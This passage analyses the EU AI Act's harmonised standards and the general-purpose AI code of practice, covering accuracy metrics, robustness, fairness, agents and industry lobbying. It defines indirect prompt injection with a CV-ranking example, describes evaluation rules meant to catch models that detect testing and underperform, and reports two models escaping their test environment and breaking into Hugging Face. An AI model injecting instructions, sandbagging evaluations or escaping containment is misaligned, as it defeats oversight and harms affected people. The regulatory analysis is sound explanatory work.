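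The data draft may come closest to a test method. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, describes it in the listing *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* as defining metrics for qualities such as representativeness and correctness. The companion draft on bias was less settled in June 2025, two months after the Commission's first deadline. Davenport (2025), who was leading the responsible working group, presented its outline that month in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, and the section on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed".

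The work on accuracy also seems to have lacked experts. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is an appeal for specialists to join the drafting. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists accuracy as a separate project that began only on 4 August 2026, though JTC 21 had worked on the subject earlier under another project number.

The drafts do not yet fit together either. The risk management draft of May 2026 relies on a document called "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the draft that JTC 21 issued under the same document number that month covers only logging. A provider who followed the reference would find nothing about human oversight. The committee can easily correct the reference once the missing standards exist.

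### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The Joint Research Centre's brief lists six qualities of a good AI Act standard. The standard should address risks to people, deal with products as well as organisations, be precise enough to check, apply across sectors, keep up with current AI techniques, and fit with the other standards. This list is not an official position. Its first two items largely explain why the Commission did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing risk to the organisation and not to the people the Act protects.

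Another reason, according to Smith, is that ISO/IEC 42001 has a company select safeguards from a list, while a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider's discretion. This rule is hard to reconcile with letting providers set their own test limits. JTC 21 seems to answer that a choice is not arbitrary if the provider has documented and justified it.

JTC 21 reused existing text where it could. In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, theDUTIES of senior management are adapted from ISO/IEC 42001, and a clause on recording corrective action is identical, so a company that already follows the international standard has done part of the work. But JTC 21 redefined "quality" to mean compliance with the law, leaving out the customer expectations that general quality standards include. Under this definition, a recruitment tool that discriminates against applicants would be of poor quality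 even if employers were very happy with it.

At least one passage still describes risk from the organisation's point of view. A note in the cybersecurity draft describes the risk that attackers will exploit a weakness "and thereby cause harm to an organization". The same draft includes the Act's own definition of risk, so the note may have little effect. Still, a provider could take it as permission to rank attacks by how much they would harm the company.

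### Declaring an accuracy level

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Suppose a company sells software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and tests two versions on 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The first version classifies everyone as healthy.

| | Cases found | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
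| First version | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99% |
| Second version | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | about 95% |

The useless version would pass a standard that required 97% accuracy, and the useful one would fail. It would be better to set a threshold for the share of cases found, but the right number depends on how the result is used. In a screening programme, a missed case is the worse error, because a follow-up test will catch the false alarms. If doctors relied on the same output to start six months of treatment, false alarms would matter much more.

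For recruitment software, it isn't even clear what a correct answer is, because an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The provider may therefore measure how often the software agrees with past recruiters, but then a program that copies biased recruiters will score well. No single accuracy figure could sensibly apply to both products.

A process requirement avoids these mistakes but leaves most of the decision to the provider. One company might require its software to find 95% of cases in images from hospitals in five countries. Its competitor might accept 80% in images from one hospital. Both could follow the same procedure and document their reasons. The Joint Research Centre accepts that a standard may be unable to prescribe thresholds for every system, but expects it to ensure that the provider's choice is "demonstrably appropriate". JTC 21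 could narrow the choice considerably without setting a threshold. It could require providers to report missed cases and false alarms separately, give the results for each relevant group of people, state the statistical uncertainty, and compare the software with current practice.

If the second version found 90 of 100 patients, its true rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 95%. Strong claims take far more data. By the 3/r rule, a company that claims to miss fewer than one case in 1,000 needs about 3,000 X-rays of people who have tuberculosis, without a single miss, to be 95% confident. One miss raises the number to about 4,750. If one person in 100 has the disease, finding 3,000 patients through ordinary screening means X-raying about 300,000 people. The images also have to represent real use, and images from one hospital's machine support few claims beyond that hospital.

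### Robust to what?

A robust system keeps working when conditions change. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that this definition means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must hold steady and under which changes. An international report that the EU has adopted describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do.

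They compare two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. The first study tested how well a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides withstood deliberate tampering. The researchers used six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and measured how often the attacks succeeded and how much worse the network became at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The second study tested the effect of a change of population. Its network learned to recognise tuberculosis from X-rays taken at a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and the researchers tested it on American X-rays. The two products are similar enough that one general standard would cover both, yet passing either test shows almost nothing about how a product would handle the other danger.

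Tamponi and colleagues think the Joint Research Centre wants standards to be both general and specific to each use, which they consider hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission is clearer in its own request, where it allows specifications for particular uses and expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them. They propose general standards for shared principles, more detailed ones for each field, and an online collection of tests that the standards bodies would keep up to date.

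Their criticism concerns the work programme as it stood in 2025, and the finished robustness standard may be more specific than they feared. But their examples show why a general text alone would be inadequate. The proposed remedy also has problems. JTC 21 has struggled to finish one set of standards, and writing a set for every field would require many more experts. Companies could suggest tests that their own products pass. And the presumption of conformity attaches to a fixed text that the Commission has reviewed, so a collection that changes every month could only be guidance.

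### Meeting the metric and missing the aim

Once a company has to meet a numerical target, its engineers will work to meet it. Their work may improve the product, or it may improve only the measured result, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Tamponi and colleagues cite work finding that batch normalisation, a technique that steadies a network's training, can improve accuracy on ordinary images but make some networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the images. A company that tuned its product to raise the accuracy it declares could therefore weaken the product's security without noticing. They also cite evidence that poor training data can make a network look more robust than it is when testers use only weak attacks. A provider that chooses its own test attacks can choose weak ones, out of ignorance or convenience.

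The same can happen with fairness. Suppose a standard required recruitment software to invite men and women to interview at equal rates. A provider could meet it by ranking the men carefully and picking the women at random. The rates would match, but qualified women would lose interviews to less qualified women.

These examples count more against relying on one published number than against measurement itself. Several measures are harder to satisfy by accident or trickery than one, especially on data the provider's engineers have not seen. The outline of the data draft includes a section on keeping test data independent. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 also requires providers to keep monitoring the system after sale and to draw on feedback from the people it affects. That could reveal a product that passes its tests but fails in use, provided those people know the software exists.

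### Fundamental rights

Two definitions of fairness can conflict even when the software makes no mistakes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Perfect software would invite exactly those people to interview, which is 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To make the rates equal by inviting 40 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and invite ten unqualified women. Engineers can calculate both results, but their training does not prepare them to decide which is fair. The answer may depend on why fewer women are qualified, or on whether the test for "qualified" was itself fair.

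Product safety methods also fit rights awkwardly. An engineer considers the probability and severity of harm and accepts the risk if it is small enough. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, however, any limit on a right must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, so discrimination is not lawful merely because it is rare. JTC 21 has tried to adapt these methods. In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, the severity of a risk to rights depends partly on how many people it affects, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether the victims are children. The provider need not express severity as a number. The risk management draft has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interference with rights, but the annex is informative, meaning it is guidance and not a requirement.

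One reply is that the people affected should help decide. An annex to the enquiry draft describes how a provider could, before design begins, start identifying the groups most likely to be harmed, consulting them on matters including what risk is acceptable, and documenting what they said. This would partly answer the question of who has to find a risk acceptable. But the annex is only guidance, and the main text only recommends consultation, saying that providers "should consider" it. A company that consulted no one could therefore still comply with the draft, even though an example beside that recommendation calls consulting workers "essential" when a company develops recruitment software.

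Consultation costs a small firm more in proportion to its size, and a firm that has already made up its mind can hold a meeting and change nothing. These objections to compulsory consultation are better arguments for exempting lower-risk products than for letting every provider decide whether to consult, including a company whose software screens millions of applicants.

Another reply is that engineers should specify how to measure and report differences between groups, while lawmakers, courts and equality bodies decide which differences are acceptable. This answer is more convincing because it gives each decision to people competent to make it and leaves a record that a court can use. But it requires public bodies to decide what is acceptable, and so far they have given providers little numerical guidance.

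Bias is also harder to measure than it sounds. To find out whether software disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider needs to know who belongs to it, and data protection law restricts such data. Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers to process this data to detect bias when "strictly necessary". In June 2025, JTC 21 was not writing a standard on this. Davenport explained that the article permits the processing but does not require it, that there was little earlier work to draw on, and that the committee lacked the specific knowledge. Nobody knew how to standardise "strictly necessary". Providers may therefore have to work out for themselves whether they can collect the data that a bias test needs.

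### Comparison with aviation's bargain

Aviation regulators accept evidence of a disciplined process instead of a measured failure rate, and JTC 21 is proposing something similar. Stable requirements, graded levels of rigour and decades of experience in service supported this approach in aviation.

Some AI tasks have stable requirements. Doctors can confirm tuberculosis with a laboratory test, so everyone can agree on what X-ray software should have found, but no such test can confirm that hiring software chose the best applicant. Aviation's requirements also come from a separate safety process, and Holloway and Graydon warned that DO-178 would work poorly in an industry where software developers wrote their own requirements. Under the enquiry draft of EN 18286, AI providers write their own requirements. The safety requirements are supposed to come from a risk management process, but the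 provider runs that process, often without outside review.

The Act and its standards mostly lack graded levels of requirements. The Act puts software for filling a warehouse job in the same high-risk class as software that reads medical scans. Providers may adjust some of their effort to the risk, but none of the texts has a table like aviation's, which automatically requires more objectives and more independent checking for more dangerous functions. The draft logging standard is a small step in that direction because it adds duties for irreversible harm.

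Little evidence has yet accumulated from AI systems in use, and aviation took decades to learn from such evidence. The standards should help to produce more, since providers will have to keep logs, monitor their products and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a failure of critical infrastructure.

The drafts are therefore most likely to be adequate for narrow tasks where someone can later establish the right answer, particularly if a notified body also checks the product. For recruitment and similar uses, compliance will be good evidence that a company worked carefully but weak evidence that its software is fair. Compliance is still useful in these cases, because without a standard a company might never write down what error rate it would accept, and an authority investigating a complaint would have less to examine.

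JTC 21 is more permissive than its aviation counterpart about models that keep learning in service. ED-324 excludes them, while the enquiry draft of EN 18286 lets a provider describe the expected changes in advance, test the system's ability to learn, and then treat later changes as planned maintenance. This may be reasonable for a spam filter, but for a high-risk system it means relying on a test to cover versions that do not exist yet.

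### Agents built on general models

Much of this framework assumes that a system has one intended purpose. A provider states the purpose, identifies hazards, collects suitable data and tests the result. An agent built on a general-purpose model can carry out many kinds of task, so it fits this sequence less well. For example, an employer might tell it to fill a vacancy, and it might then search the web, write to candidates, rank them and arrange interviews.

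The Commission's request leaves out the Act's duties for general-purpose models, but the Joint Research Centre expects the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain such models. One difficulty is that the provider of the recruitment agent usually did not train the model, so it cannot check whether the training data were representative, and the developer may replace the model with a new version. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 makes the provider responsible for checking supplied components and controlling them through its own quality system. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it gives a ten-person company no power over a large model developer, so in practice the company will have to rely on testing the agent from outside.

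Such testing is difficult because an agent takes many steps. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly 10 million sequences, and a few thousand test cases cover very few of them. Even if each step goes right 99% of the time, a task of 20 steps goes right only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. An accuracy standard written with X-ray readers in mind might allow a provider to declare only the accuracy of each step, which would mislead employers about how often the whole task succeeds.

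JTC 21's cybersecurity draft defines indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, a job applicant could add a line of white text to a CV telling an AI agent to rank that CV first. But judging by its contents list, the draft has only about one page on threats to generative models, compared with about eleven on other attacks. That may be because there is little settled practice to draw on. Under the risk management draft, providers judge their systems against the "state of the art", which means generally accepted good practice and does not necessarily include experimental research. Much of the relevant knowledge about agents is still experimental, so providers have few accepted methods to compare their own with.

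The process requirements apply to agents better than fixed thresholds would. A provider can log every action, watch for new risks and withdraw a product that misbehaves, whatever the agent was doing. It can also restrict the agent enough to test it much like conventional recruitment software, for instance by letting it rank applications but not contact anyone or search the web. Customers would then lose many of the functions they wanted an agent for.

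## The code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

The company that trains the model behind an AI agent has duties of its own under the AI Act, even if another company sells the agent. These duties come from a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter, and Parliament and the member states added it later, according to the European Parliament's researchers.

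According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the idea of regulating general-purpose AI models came so late that lawmakers left the duties rather vague. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, less than 13 months after the Act's publication, but a harmonised standard takes about three years just to draft. Lawmakers therefore provided for a code of practice, a voluntary text that sets out one way to comply. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested any standards for these models.

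### Drafting in a year

The Commission launched the work in July 2024, and its AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* gives the original plan, which was to hold a first meeting on 30 September and complete four rounds of drafting by April 2025.

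The first draft came out in mid-November and drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission. Two more public drafts followed, the last in March 2025. The Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process, although it had earlier announced about 1,000 participants.

The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025), ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties took effect. The work took 12 months from its launch, or a little over nine from the first meeting.

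### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, updated since then, lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission does not explain the difference, but it warns that some signatures may not appear immediately, so the shorter list doesn't prove that anyone withdrew.

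Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) names seven suppliers whose models are behind most AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed part of it, and Meta refused. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are not on the Commission's list of signatories. All seven have the same legal duties for models they offer in the EU, but those that did not sign must show compliance another way.

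### What the safety chapter requires

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments in this chapter. Every signatory must examine four risks:

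- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people

Suppose a company is developing a model that knows a lot of biology. It first defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The lowest tier might include models that help a beginner no more than a search engine does, and a higher tier might include models that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. At least one tier must be above the present model's abilities, so the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous.

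The company then tests the model. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The testers must also reduce the chance that the model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The company can skip this outside testing if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, or if the model is no more capable or risky than one already accepted as safe.

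If the risk is not acceptable after allowing a margin for error, the company may not go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. By the time it releases the model, it must normally send the AI Office a report with its reasons, its test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It must also protect the model from theft, planning at a minimum for attacks by about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

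After release, the provider must report serious incidents. The deadline is two days if the model contributed to a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

### Legal weight and enforcement

Samwald and colleagues write that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory therefore lacks the presumption of conformity that a cited harmonised standard gives. If the AI Office thought a company's tests for biological risk were too weak, the company could point to the code but might still have to defend the tests.

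Companies that sign get more predictable treatment. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission also promises to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. This assurance is firmer than the one aviation companies had from the certification authorities' interim papers before DO-178C.

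For the first year, until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not fine anyone. It discussed compliance with the companies and treated signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require safeguards and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

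The AI Office still prefers discussion, but it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying another way. The Office has also gained a scientific panel of 60 experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

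An incident just before the enforcement powers began showed why they matter. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI may still have met the code's five-day reporting deadline, since a report to the AI Office would not necessarily be public. But by October the Commission was facing wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes.

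### Faster to write and easier to revise

The code took 12 months, while EN 18286, the first of the AI Act's standards, took 38 months from request to publication. The comparison is a little unfair to JTC 21, which did not have the final law from the start, as the code's drafters did. If both are counted from July 2024, JTC 21 took 27 months to get one standard cited.

Most of the difference probably comes from who made the decisions. The 13 experts could read conflicting submissions and choose a wording without consensus among the participants or the approval of 34 national bodies. For EN 18286, comments and a second national vote took more than five months.

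The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, compared with at least every five for a European standard. Some duties can also become stricter as research advances, without a revision, because signatories must often use "state of the art" methods. The drafters define these as methods at the forefront of research, beyond what most companies already do.

This flexibility makes it harder for a company to know when it has done enough. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret just one of the ten commitments. That commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for which risks, a subject less technical than some others in the code.

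### Companies' access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that model providers had special workshops with the working groups' chairs. The invitation list reportedly included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. In the meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. They got a workshop for civil society after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

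Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the Commission denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone could take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of dedicated workshops for providers. It had promised to share the minutes with all participants, but the campaigners' sources said they never received them. Google complained that other groups heavily outnumbered model developers.

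The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had been helping Microsoft promote its AI assistant in France. The two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). A specialist in public management said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they could have affected what the drafters read, but there is no evidence that they changed the text.

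Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that providers should no longer all have to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". In the third draft, the experts made that assessment optional. They also weakened the copyright chapter, so that companies using other people's datasets would only have to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information, rather than carry out "copyright due diligence".

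According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters justified leaving discrimination off the compulsory list by arguing that a model's developer cannot foresee all its uses, so the companies that build products with it should be responsible for violations of rights. The Act also limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. However, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's preamble names discrimination among the risks. Developers cannot foresee every cyberattack either, but cyberattacks stayed on the compulsory list.

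After protests from rights groups and members of Parliament, the experts reversed part of the change. Under the final code, providers must consider discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights when identifying systemic risks, but they decide whether those risks count as systemic. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, welcomed the wider list of risks and the requirement for outside evaluation, which the industry had resisted.

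Companies may have gained more at the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access in the last weeks. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Benifei also said model providers had obtained important concessions.

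This is stronger evidence of industry influence than anyone has published about JTC 21. Companies opposed a requirement, and the drafters then weakened it for a reason that is only partly convincing. But outsiders could see this because the AI Office published the drafts, whereas JTC 21's working drafts are confidential. The companies could also threaten not to sign the code, a threat they lack in a standards committee. The code was voluntary and would have achieved little without the main developers, and Meta's refusal to sign showed that the threat was real.

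### What the code asks compared with the standards

| | Code's safety chapter | Standards for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | The most advanced general-purpose models | Systems for listed uses or in regulated products |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | Provider | Mostly the provider |
| Outside testing | Usually required | Mostly left to the provider, unless a notified body is involved |
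| Report to an authority before or at release | Normally required | Mostly not required |
| Legal effect | Recognised way to show compliance | Presumption of conformity once cited |

The code is stricter on outside checks, but a model does not need the AI Office's approval before release in the way that an aircraft needs an aviation authority's. The office may receive the full report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version.

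Both approaches let the provider decide what counts as passing. A signatory can even express its estimate of a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office is enforcing rules whose terms companies partly define themselves, including what counts as enough testing. She proposes a public classification of such choices. Signatories already have to justify their risk criteria to the Office, so her criticism applies more to what the public can see, which is at most a summary, and to the difficulty of comparing companies' criteria.

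*AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the code and the standards cover different layers and cannot replace each other. A model developer follows the code, and a company that builds a recruitment agent with the model follows the standards. Both can fail to address discrimination. The code's drafters left most of the responsibility for dealing with it to the company building the agent. The developer must give that company some documentation, but this may not be enough to find out why the agent favours certain applicants.

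### Two other fast routes

The Commission can also write common specifications for high-risk systems itself if the standards are late. Under Article 41 of the Act, a system that meets them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that meets a cited standard, so they would carry more legal weight than the code. By doing so, the Commission would give up the standards bodies' national votes and much of the expertise that companies supply for free. In July 2025 Pouget and colleagues found no public sign that the Commission planned to use this power, and a year later lawmakers gave the lack of common specifications as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

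The United States has set a much shorter deadline. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

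The announcement left about eight weeks for the work, less than the 12 weeks that a European standard spends in public enquiry alone. Such a schedule leaves little time for outsiders to comment or for drafters to test the requirements. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The underlying commitments are voluntary, so they do not have the legal force of the AI Act. Because the standards cover internal controls, meeting them would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.
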